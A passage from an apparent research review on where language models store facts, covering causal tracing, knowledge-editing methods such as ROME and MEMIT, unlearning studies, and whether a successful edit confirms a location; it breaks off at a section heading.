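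From this they inferred that middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add stored information about it, that these additions build up over several layers, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well. So even the paper that did most to establish this expectation described a region of interchangeable layers rather than a separate layer for each fact. The paper also introduced ROME, a method for editing a fact in one of these MLPs.

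### Ten layers at a time

Meng and colleagues report in an appendix that restoring the output of a single MLP hardly changed the answer, so they restored ten neighboring MLPs at once. To measure the effect "at" layer 17, where the average for MLPs peaked, they restored the MLPs in layers 13 to 22, a fifth of the network. In a 28-layer model such as GPT-J, ten layers are more than a third. Hase and colleagues restored five layers by default.

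A ten-layer window blurs the map. If a fact depended only on the MLP in layer 20, all ten windows that include that layer would restore the answer, so the map would show an effect at every layer from 15 to 24. Neighboring points also share nine of their ten layers, so the curve will look smooth even if single layers contribute very unevenly.

Averaging over facts blurs the peak further. If half of the facts depended on layer 12 and the other half on layer 22, the average could look much the same as if every fact depended a little on both. So the smooth peak in the middle of GPT-2 XL fits very different arrangements. Restoring a single MLP has only a weak effect, which is evidence against the simplest arrangement, where one MLP holds the whole fact. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the other MLPs still add outputs computed from the noised subject, and these may outweigh the restored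 MLP's correct output.

### Recall in stages

In 2023 Mor Geva, with a different group of colleagues, described recall as a process with several stages, in "Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models". Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, combine this account with related work. Applied to the Eiffel Tower prompt, it goes as follows:

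- Attention in the early layers gathers the parts of the name at its last token, so that the vector at "Tower" represents the Eiffel Tower and not just any tower.
- Early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to that vector, such as its city, its country and perhaps its builder.
- Information about the relation, here "is in the city of", reaches the last position. From there, attention picks out the attribute that the prompt asks for and brings over "Paris".

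On this account, MLPs supply the facts, but attention has to work both before and after them. Damaging either the MLPs or attention can stop the model from answering that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so losing the answer doesn't show which of them stored the fact.

The stages can overlap. According to other studies that Hochman and colleagues cite, when the relation comes after the subject, as it does here, MLPs and attention in deeper layers can also supply the fact at the positions of "city" and "of". For such prompts, a search confined to the subject's last token would miss part of the process.

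### The same region in another kind of model

Some of the best recent evidence for a typical region comes from masked diffusion language models. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps rather than writing from left to right, and every position can draw on the text on both sides. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and in two ordinary models of similar size, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. In all four, the strongest early effect was in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject.

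In an ordinary model, "Eiffel" cannot draw on "Tower", so the last token might matter only because it is the first place where the whole name is available. In a diffusion model, the vector at "Eiffel" can reflect the whole name too, so the last token could easily have mattered less, but it still stood out. The match between LLaDA and the ordinary models is especially informative because LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch. Dream started from the weights of Qwen 2.5 and may have inherited the pattern.

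The peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Those models' lower confidence in their answers wasn't the only reason, since the difference remained when Park and Jo compared facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence. They also confirmed the region with two other methods, one of which switches MLPs off and so doesn't depend on restoring a window of layers in a noised run. The results all come from one dataset of short factual sentences, so they provide little evidence about knowledge that takes more than a few words to ask for.

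### How much an MLP can hold

In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) used theory to study how many facts an MLP can store. They treat a fact as a pair of vectors, a key for the question and a value for the answer. An MLP stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger inner product with the right value than with any other value. The margin is the difference between the inner product with the right value and the largest inner product with any other value.

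There is a limit that no method of storage can beat. With a million possible answers, each fact takes about 20 bits, so a million facts take 20 million bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights has to grow at least in proportion to $F \log F$, where $F$ is the number of facts. Garcia and colleagues constructed MLPs that reach this rate. For keys and values that point in evenly spread directions, the smallest margin is at least

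$$\gamma_{\min} \ge 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons, $d$ the number of dimensions of the input, and $C$ a constant. The 1 comes from the correct fact, and the square root is interference from all the others. Since $m d$ is proportional to the number of weights, a network twice as large can hold almost twice as many facts at the same margin. To match the number of facts, the best earlier construction of this kind needed 10 to 104 times as many weights as their most efficient version.

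They also inserted a trained MLP of this kind into a small transformer. The transformer answered reliably only when the margin was clearly above zero, because attention passes slightly wrong keys to the MLP, and these small errors can produce wrong answers when the margin is narrow.

In this theory, each fact makes a small contribution to many weights, and the facts overlap. Garcia and colleagues note that models with one fact per neuron cannot reach the optimal rate. If real networks are this efficient, we should expect facts to be in MLPs but not in particular neurons, which would also explain why the search for knowledge neurons did so poorly. Garcia and colleagues show that MLPs are well suited to storing facts, but they assume, without testing it, that language models keep their facts there.

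Attention layers can store facts too. In a 2024 study of knowledge capacity, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers on invented biographies and estimated that the networks could hold about two bits of knowledge per parameter. Networks without MLPs came close to the same rate when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. We therefore can't infer from the amount of knowledge a model holds that its facts are in MLPs, though the result doesn't show where a network with both attention and MLPs stores them.

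### Early attention in Qwen models

The region might also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. In GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model, restoring early MLPs had the largest effect, as expected. In Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and in a version of it that DeepSeek had trained further, restoring attention in the earliest layers had a large effect.

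The severing test gave a different answer. In this test, researchers restore the residual stream but hold one component's output at its noised value, and measure how much of the recovery disappears. Choe and colleagues did this to the attention layer and the MLP layer in which the effects were most concentrated:

| Model | Recovery lost after severing the MLP | Recovery lost after severing attention |
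|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | about 70% | about 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 89% | about 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | about 84% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B | about 84% | about 0% |

On this measure, MLPs matter most in every model, and attention matters less in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues think the severing test is at fault, because information can travel through other attention layers when one is blocked. They therefore set the output of five neighboring layers to zero at the last subject token and measured what share of the model's 50 highest-rated tokens resembled words that appear with the subject on Wikipedia. In the two Qwen-based models, this share fell substantially when they blocked early attention. They conclude that such models keep much of their factual knowledge in the early attention layers.

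Another explanation fits all three tests. Early attention may gather the parts of the name, as in the staged account, while MLPs supply the facts. Restoring attention would then help, because it supplies the MLPs with the subject's full name. Severing it would usually do little, since a restored vector at "Tower" already includes what attention brought over from "Eiffel". Blocking it from the start would do harm, because the MLPs would receive an incomplete name.

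Meng and colleagues had seen this pattern in 2022, when they found stronger early attention effects in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 and considered whether attention might store more of the facts in those models. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues followed this up in GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). Severing attention made little difference there too, and they suggested that the early effect came from recognizing the subject's name. Testing subjects with one-token names would help decide between the explanations, because the model doesn't need to combine several tokens to recognize them. If blocking early attention did as much harm for these subjects as for those with longer names, early attention would have to be doing something other than combining the name's tokens.

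The division between families is also less clean than it appears from the four models in the table. Early attention had a strong effect in GPT-2 Large as well. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, Choe and colleagues found no early-attention effect when they restored activations, but the share of related words fell clearly when they blocked early attention. Across the Qwen family, restoring either early attention or early MLPs helped. Park and Jo likewise found an extra attention effect in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, but the MLPs remained the main site.

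So the evidence doesn't support assuming that MLPs play an equally large role in every model, but it isn't strong enough to show that Qwen models store their facts in attention either. Meng and colleagues had suggested that early attention might be stronger in models with fewer layers, because these have to gather the name more quickly. But Choe and colleagues found no clear effect like this in some of the smallest models, such as GPT-2 Small and Medium, and they consider the cause of the differences unresolved.

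### One fact, several places

An average can have a clear peak even if few facts peak there, and the original data gave a hint of this. Restoring ten MLPs in GPT-2 XL at the location that was best on average raised the average probability of the right answer from 8.5 to 15.0 percent, recovering about 35 percent of the gap. When Meng and colleagues picked the best location for each prompt separately, the average rose to 23.6 percent, or about 82 percent of the gap. Some of this difference is an artifact, since choosing the highest of many values also selects for luck, but the difference is large enough that luck probably doesn't explain all of it.

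The token position varied as well. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" didn't matter. Hase and colleagues later traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that many peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

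Even for a single fact, the layer identified can change with the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues used their tool to trace where GPT-2 XL holds the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" led to layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12, and "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" to layer 20. For the Space Needle, they got layers 18 and 14. If a fact were stored in one place, rewording the prompt shouldn't change the layer.

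These few illustrations are not a statistical test, and Benz and colleagues say that the results still tended to fall in one region. The prompts also differ in more than wording, since "the most iconic structure in" could sensibly continue with "France" or "the world". If the trace restores ten layers at a time, as in the original method, a peak at layer 12 covers layers 8 to 17 and a peak at layer 20 covers layers 16 to 25. These ranges overlap only in layers 16 and 17, so the results are hard to reconcile with one fixed set of layers, but a shift of four layers could be mostly an effect of restoring ten layers at once.

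Hochman and colleagues asked which layers a model needs to recall a fact. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They first looked for the earliest layer after which the model needs no further processing of the name. To test a layer, they copied its output vectors at "Angela Merkel" into all higher layers. If the model still answered "German", the higher layers did no essential processing at that position.

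They then removed as many of the remaining layers as they could. At each step, the search sends the representation of Merkel directly to a later layer and fills the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer changes to "English", the jump was too long and the search tries a shorter one. If the answer is still "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary for this fact. In their illustration, jumping to layer 5 changed the answer, but jumping to layer 4 and from there to layer 8 didn't. The layers that remain form a path, and removing any of them would lose the answer.

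The models finished processing the name early, on average at layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, so "the middle of the network" is a loose description for them. The average path had 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the initial lookup of the word vectors, so most facts needed more than one layer. In Qwen, 78.6 percent of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1 percent in Llama, so the title's description of recall as "non-contiguous" fits Qwen much better.

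When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into higher layers, it found a different working path for 80.1 percent of the facts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper, on average at layer 13.93 in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could combine the beginning of one path with the end of the other and still get the right answer. Their search tries the longest jump first and doesn't examine every combination, so there are probably more paths than it found.

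A layer on one of these paths may not contain any part of the fact, and may only put the name into a form that a later layer can use. The jumps also skip whole layers, both attention and MLP, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters. The depth of the alternative paths depends on how the skipped layers are filled. When the researchers used earlier activations from the Merkel prompt instead of activations about Gates, the average end of these paths in Llama moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73, while the main paths hardly changed.

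The model may also never use the alternative paths unless someone interferes with it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that these paths may be leftovers from training. But the paths work when the researchers route the name through them, so showing that a few layers suffice to produce a fact doesn't show that the model needs those layers.

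## Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Locating a fact with causal tracing mostly does not show where to edit it. On average, tracing points to a region where edits work well, but the trace of an individual fact is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. The evidence on deleting knowledge is more mixed, and some ways of choosing which weights to change seem to make a deletion harder to undo.

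### ROME and MEMIT

The reasoning behind "locate, then edit" is that if the MLP in layer 6 holds the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, someone who wants the model to answer "Rome" should change only that MLP. Causal tracing identifies the layer, and an editing method makes the change.

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, changes one matrix in one MLP: the output matrix $W$, which turns the neuron activations into the MLP's output. Meng and colleagues treat the whole pattern of activations as the key $k$ and the output $Wk$ as the value. An edit takes three steps:

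1. Find the key. The researchers run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts, and average the neuron activations at the name's last token.
2. Find the value. By gradient descent, they search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were.
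3. Change $W$ so that the key $k_*$ now produces the value $v_*$, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys that normally occur, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $k_*^\top C^{-1}k$. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1. Then a key at right angles to the Eiffel Tower's key keeps its old output, and a key whose inner product with the Eiffel Tower's key is 0.1 gets a tenth of the change that the Eiffel Tower's key gets. The added matrix is "rank one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

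None of these steps requires the edited layer to have stored the old fact. Gradient descent finds an output vector for that layer that makes the model produce "Rome", given what the other layers contribute.

ROME works well for single facts. Meng and colleagues used it to insert 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After each edit, they checked whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. It did in 100.0 percent of cases, and in 96.4 percent when they reworded the prompt. For related subjects that the edit should not affect, the model still gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 87.9 percent on reworded prompts, but only 40.4 percent on related subjects. An edit works in one direction only, so a model that learns a new location for the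 Space Needle does not automatically learn a new landmark for Seattle.

Performance starts to deteriorate at about 32 edits when researchers apply ROME repeatedly to the same model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads them over several layers. For GPT-J, the team chose layers 3 to 8 because severing the MLPs changed the traces a lot up to layer 8 and less after it.

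For each fact, MEMIT first finds a vector that would produce the new answer if it stood in the residual stream after layer 8. It then changes the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the distance to that vector, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest, so all six contribute about equally. Within a layer, the change to the matrix is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

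where $K_1$ contains the keys of the new facts, $R$ the differences between the desired and current outputs, and $C_0$ represents the old keys. ROME forces the new key to give exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT finds a compromise between old and new facts. A larger $C_0$ protects the old ones more.

After 10,000 edits, GPT-J preferred the new answer in 98.9 percent of cases and for 88.6 percent of reworded prompts. Accuracy on related subjects fell from 83.5 to 73.7 percent. ROME scored about 50 percent on all three measures.

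### One fact at a time

Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing only on average. They tried their editing method, ROME, at every layer of GPT-2 XL and found that edits carried over to rewordings best at about layer 18, close to the peak in the traces. But the averages can agree even if tracing and editing results are unrelated for individual facts. Layer 6, for example, might be a good place to edit any fact for reasons unrelated to storage. If facts also trace to layer 6 on average, the averages will match, even though the trace of a particular fact is useless for choosing where to edit it.

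Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each with a false answer, at nine of the model's 28 layers in turn. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

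If an edit raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49/0.98, or 0.5. The tracing effect is the highest restored fraction across the prompt's tokens, using a window of five MLPs.

Facts with a strong trace at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there than facts with a weak one, with a correlation of −0.13. If tracing showed where to edit, they should have been easier. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

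Hase and colleagues also predicted the rewrite score from the choice of layer and the tracing effect. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance (R²), the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added only 0.1 percentage points to what the layer explained.

Inserting a false answer may have been the wrong comparison, since tracing restores a true one. So they also tried versions of the editing problem that were closer to tracing. They used four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and fine-tuning of one layer or of five, with a limit on how far the weights could move. The table shows each of the five problems for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", along with the largest increase in explained variance from adding the tracing effect, across all methods.

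| Problem | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer, "Sweden", more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise blurs the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely while noise blurs the subject | 3.2 points |

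Fact forcing has the same input and goal as causal tracing, so a connection was most likely to appear there. With fine-tuning, the tracing effect alone explained about 10 percent of the variance, but most of this overlapped with the choice of layer. Even here, someone editing the model would have done better to ignore the trace and always choose an early-to-middle layer.

### Almost every edit succeeded

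ROME's average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. The correlation of −0.13 is weak evidence by itself because it depends on a few poor edits and on differences such as 0.990 versus 0.995, which may be mostly noise.

The R² of 0.947 also mainly shows that the last layer is a bad choice, and is weak evidence about whether layer 5 is better than layer 21. ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject's last token. In the last layer, no later attention head can carry that change to the end of the prompt, so the edit has almost no way to affect the answer. If the score is 0 at the last layer and averages 0.98 at the other eight, that difference alone produces a variance of about 0.095. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply a total variance of about 0.10,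 so a rule that predicts failure at the last layer and success everywhere else would explain about 94 percent of the variance.

Their other results don't have this problem. For reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9 percent of the variance in ROME's success, so tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added only 2.4 points. Across all methods and problems, tracing never added more than 2.7 points for rewordings or 2.0 points for related subjects. When MEMIT inserted false answers, the layer explained 67.7 percent of the variance in the rewrite score, and tracing added 0.1 points.

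Part of the unexplained variance must be noise, so even a perfect measure of location would not explain all of it. But noise would only weaken a positive relationship. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for the original prompt, rewordings and related subjects, the average was somewhat negatively related to the trace at most layers.

Another possibility is that facts are so spread out that every edit hits part of them. To test this, they selected the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. For these, the trace added 0.2 points to the R² for ROME. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero.

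The exception is fact forcing with fine-tuning. The 3.2 points are about 9 percent of the variance the layer had left unexplained. This modest connection suggests that traces contain some information about editing when the two tasks closely match.

The best layer also depends on what counts as a good edit. Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, for example whether the model still described an island as an island after its location was edited. Later layers usually did better on this measure, while earlier layers tended to do better on the others. Including this measure reduced the differences between layers and moved the best layers slightly toward the middle.

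The ceiling weakens the main numbers but doesn't overturn the conclusion that a fact's trace is of little use for choosing where to edit the fact. The evidence comes from short factual prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters.

### Why can an edit work elsewhere?

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing measures where activations carry information about a fact while the model runs, whereas editing tests where a change in the weights can alter the answer. They still see some value in tracing, because it helped to show that the subject's last token matters, and ROME works better at that token than at others.

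They also suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a large enough change in one can override what five or ten others contribute. They found this surprising, because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues had been less worried about that dependence when they conjectured that the middle MLPs are interchangeable. Both papers cite a 2021 study by Sumu Zhao and colleagues, one as evidence that changing the order of layers does little harm and the other as evidence that it can do a lot of harm. Both could be right if the harm depends on which layers change places.

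A related explanation is that an edit works by changing a stage that the computation has to pass through. Before attention heads can copy the city from "Tower" to the end of the prompt, the vector at "Tower" has to contain something about the city. An edit at any earlier layer can put "Rome" there, whichever layers supplied "Paris". If so, an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact.

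On this account, edits should work over a wide range of layers and fail after the heads have finished copying. Edits do fail at the last layer, but they would on any account. ROME's score of above 96 percent as late as layer 25 is harder to explain. Perhaps some heads in the last three layers still copy from the subject, and gradient descent finds an output strong enough to change the answer through them. Such an edit might work for one prompt but not others, which would fit Meng and colleagues' finding that edits in the middle layers carried over best to rewordings.

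*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) also supports distinguishing where a fact is stored from where it can be edited. Oskin trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 Small architecture, then used a single spare neuron to add an association the model lacked. The target token rose from rank 578 to rank 1 among the model's predictions, and the loss on other text increased by only 0.25%. The neuron didn't need to hold a related fact beforehand.

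How much of such a change survives depends on the layer where it is made. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths. This is one way the choice of layer could matter a great deal for an edit while the fact's original location hardly matters. Still, adding a new association may be easier than replacing an old one, because the rest of the network may continue to support the old one.

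### Removing knowledge

Location might matter more for unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge, such as private data, from a trained model while preserving the rest. An edit can make a model answer "Rome" while "Paris" remains somewhere in the weights, and someone may later recover it.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from knowing the location. They first tested three existing methods for finding the relevant weights. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B had to forget a tenth of a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Each method selected 10 percent of the value vectors, which MLP neurons add to the residual stream, and the researchers updated only these during unlearning. A score from 0 to 1 summarized how well the model forgot the target answers while keeping the others. In Llama, the three methods scored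 between 0.491 and 0.525, and a random 10 percent scored 0.529. In OLMo, the methods scored at most 0.542, and a random 10 percent scored 0.582.

The localization methods may have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the knowledge would go. They first trained each model on the answers it should keep. Then they chose a random 10 percent of the value vectors and trained the model on the remaining answers by changing only those vectors. Finally, they tried to remove these later answers by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10 percent.

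Using the right vectors made no clear difference. With one common unlearning method in Llama, the score was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. The researchers made 16 such comparisons across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, and the lowest p-value was 0.31. With five random seeds per condition, they could have missed a small benefit. In a further test on Llama, they trained the MLP outputs directly to match those of the model that had never learned the answers. The wrong vectors could reproduce these outputs about as well as the right ones.

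Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reached a more favorable conclusion about localization. Following the staged account of recall, they fine-tuned only the lookup MLPs, which add information about the subject. One task was to change the sport that two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they first identified the components that affect the answer directly, then looked for the MLPs that affect it through those components.

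They agreed with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, finding that editing the components it selected was often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. But edits to the lookup MLPs carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, producing the new sport at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than the other methods did. These edits were also harder to undo. The researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63 percent of the forgotten answers after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20 percent after edits to the lookup MLPs.

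The relearning result comes from a single task. In the other tasks, the models relearned the answers either too easily or hardly at all, whichever components the researchers had edited. When the task was to change the sport of every basketball player, for instance, most choices of components did about equally well. Guo and colleagues also used probes to show that the lookup edits left less of the original knowledge in the activations. This check is less independent than the multiple-choice and relearning tests, because they had also used probes to choose the layers.

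### Why the unlearning studies disagree

Lee and colleagues compared two random sets of value vectors from the entire model, so both sets included parts of every stage of recall. Guo and colleagues compared different stages. The stage may matter even if the choice of vectors within it makes little difference. This would also fit the idea that edits work by intervening at a necessary stage.

The studies also differ in where the knowledge came from and in how they tested its removal. Guo and colleagues edited facts that the models had learned in ordinary training, whereas Lee and colleagues planted theirs in chosen vectors. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to normal training. They measured the trade-off between forgetting and keeping knowledge, but didn't try to teach the forgotten answers again. If the main benefit of a good location is that the knowledge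 stays removed, their test would not detect it. To settle this, researchers could plant facts in known stages of a model, unlearn them at the same or different stages, and then try to recover them.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of invented people in randomly chosen weights of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Three existing unlearning methods barely targeted those weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" that could change only the weights holding them. So an unlearning method can stop a model from giving an answer while mostly changing other weights.

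The difference appeared when the researchers tried to recover the forgotten information. They trained the models to answer questions about other invented people, then asked for each forgotten address 200 times. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses, but for phone and license numbers, the best existing method was just as resistant.

It is hard to say how much of the advantage came from the location. The oracle also used a different unlearning algorithm from the other three methods, and the main comparison lacks Lee and colleagues' control, in which the same algorithm is restricted to the wrong weights. Boglioni and colleagues also planted the details to forget and the details to keep in separate weights, so changing only the first set of weights helped protect the details to keep. In Lee and colleagues' models, however, the chosen vectors had already been involved in learning the answers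 to keep.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) offers some evidence about knowledge that nobody had planted. It located weight vectors that encode particular concepts in two language models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to extract it.

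The damage from unlearning may depend less on where knowledge is stored than on how much it overlaps with other knowledge. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia. They directed what each model learned from biology articles into one attention head and 64 MLP neurons per layer, for a share of training that ranged from none to all of it. The larger this share, the less the model's representations of biology overlapped with those of other topics. They then applied three unlearning methods that were not given the location of the biology knowledge. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the least overlap had about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge under two of the methods. Under the third, the damage was lower by a factor of about 1.3, but the error ranges overlapped.

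This could explain why a correct location sometimes doesn't help. If the weights that hold a fact also support many others, changing them damages those too. But confining biology to a few components changes both where it is stored and how much it overlaps with other topics, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may have changed other properties too.

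### Do editors still rely on tracing?

Some editing papers run new causal traces, while others reuse earlier results or choose components in another way. Park and Jo ran new traces for their 2026 paper on editing diffusion language models. Guo and colleagues looked for the lookup stage instead. MemFlex, which Lee and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues both included in their comparisons, selects components by their gradients. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still includes knowledge editing via localization among the field's safety applications.

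AlphaEdit, a 2025 method based on ROME and MEMIT, improves the edit to a layer rather than the choice of layer. It restricts the change $\Delta$ to the layer's weights $W$ so that $\Delta K_0 = 0$, where $K_0$ contains the keys of knowledge to preserve. Those keys then produce the same outputs as before, because $(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$.

When Boglioni and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, they edited early-to-middle layers because AlphaEdit's developers had found that range to work. They didn't run causal tracing on their own models. They had planted the personal details at random across all layers except the last two, so the edited range could contain only some of them. Of the methods they tested, AlphaEdit made the models forget the least. The choice of layers can't fully explain this, since AlphaEdit was no more precise within the components it did edit. These few cases show that researchers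 sometimes reuse a range of layers without tracing again, but they don't show how common this is.

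## Does a successful edit show that the location was right?

A successful edit is weak evidence for a location unless equally good edits fail elsewhere. Researchers often propose a location, intervene there, see the behavior change as expected, and count this as confirmation. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe this as a template that many interpretability studies follow. Written out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

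1. If a location is responsible for a behavior, intervening there changes the behavior.
2. Intervening at this location changed the behavior.
3. If this location were not responsible, intervening there would not have changed the behavior.
4. Therefore, this location is responsible.

A successful edit shows that the location was right only if the same edit would have failed at a wrong location. That assumption is the weak part of the argument, and papers seldom state it. The more often an intervention succeeds at wrong locations, the less its success supports the chosen one. Hase and colleagues found that ROME could insert a false answer at almost every layer they tried.

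### Truthfulness in 16 heads

Wang and Veitch tested the weak premise on inference-time intervention, a well-known method that Kenneth Li and colleagues developed to make language models more truthful. They used Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 7B with 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Each question has, on average, about three true answers and four false ones.

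The method trains a probe on each head's output to tell whether the model has read a true or a false answer, and keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads, it subtracts the average output on false answers from the average output on true ones, and adds a scaled version of the resulting vector whenever the model generates a token. Fine-tuned GPT models grade the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main score is the product of the two grades, so a model that always declined to answer would score badly despite being truthful.

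Li and colleagues reported that intervening on the 16 heads worked, and that intervening on all heads made the model no more truthful. Wang and Veitch added a comparison with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Intervening on the chosen heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and intervening on random heads often had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would have stopped there and concluded that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

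The comparison wasn't quite fair, though, because the same activations determined both which heads to choose and what to add to them. If a head's output hardly differs between true and false answers, the difference between the two averages is mostly noise. Adding that noise to the head does little for truthfulness, even if a better vector might do more. So Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible intervention at each location.

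They trained the interventions on pairs of a true and a false answer to the same question, so that the model would favor the true one. In a layer whose heads have the combined output $o$ and whose output matrix is $W$, the intervention changes the residual stream $r$ to

$$r' = r + (a^\top o)\, W b$$

where $b$ is the vector added to the heads' outputs, and $a$ determines how strongly to add it for the current input. To confine the intervention to certain heads, Wang and Veitch set $b$ to zero for all the others. As a ceiling, they trained the same kind of change without this restriction, across the attention output matrices of the whole model. This is what "tuning the full model" means here, and the MLPs stayed as they were.

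The unrestricted version did far better than the original method. With optimized interventions, the 16 chosen heads came close to matching it, but the random sets often did just as well. Without that comparison, the chosen heads' performance would have looked like excellent evidence for the location.

Intervening on 16 heads may change enough of a model to make it do anything, so Wang and Veitch also optimized interventions on 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these interventions matched tuning the full model, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy.

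If those 24 heads are typical, the intervention would work at more than 200 of the 1,024 heads, though with so small a sample, anything from about 100 to 400 is plausible. A random set of 16 would then contain at least one such head about 98 percent of the time, which could alone explain why the random sets did so well. If an intervention works at 5 out of 24 random heads, a success at a particular head can raise the odds that this head is special by a factor of at most 4.8, which is far too little to single out one head among 1,024.

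### Does an optimized edit add new behavior?

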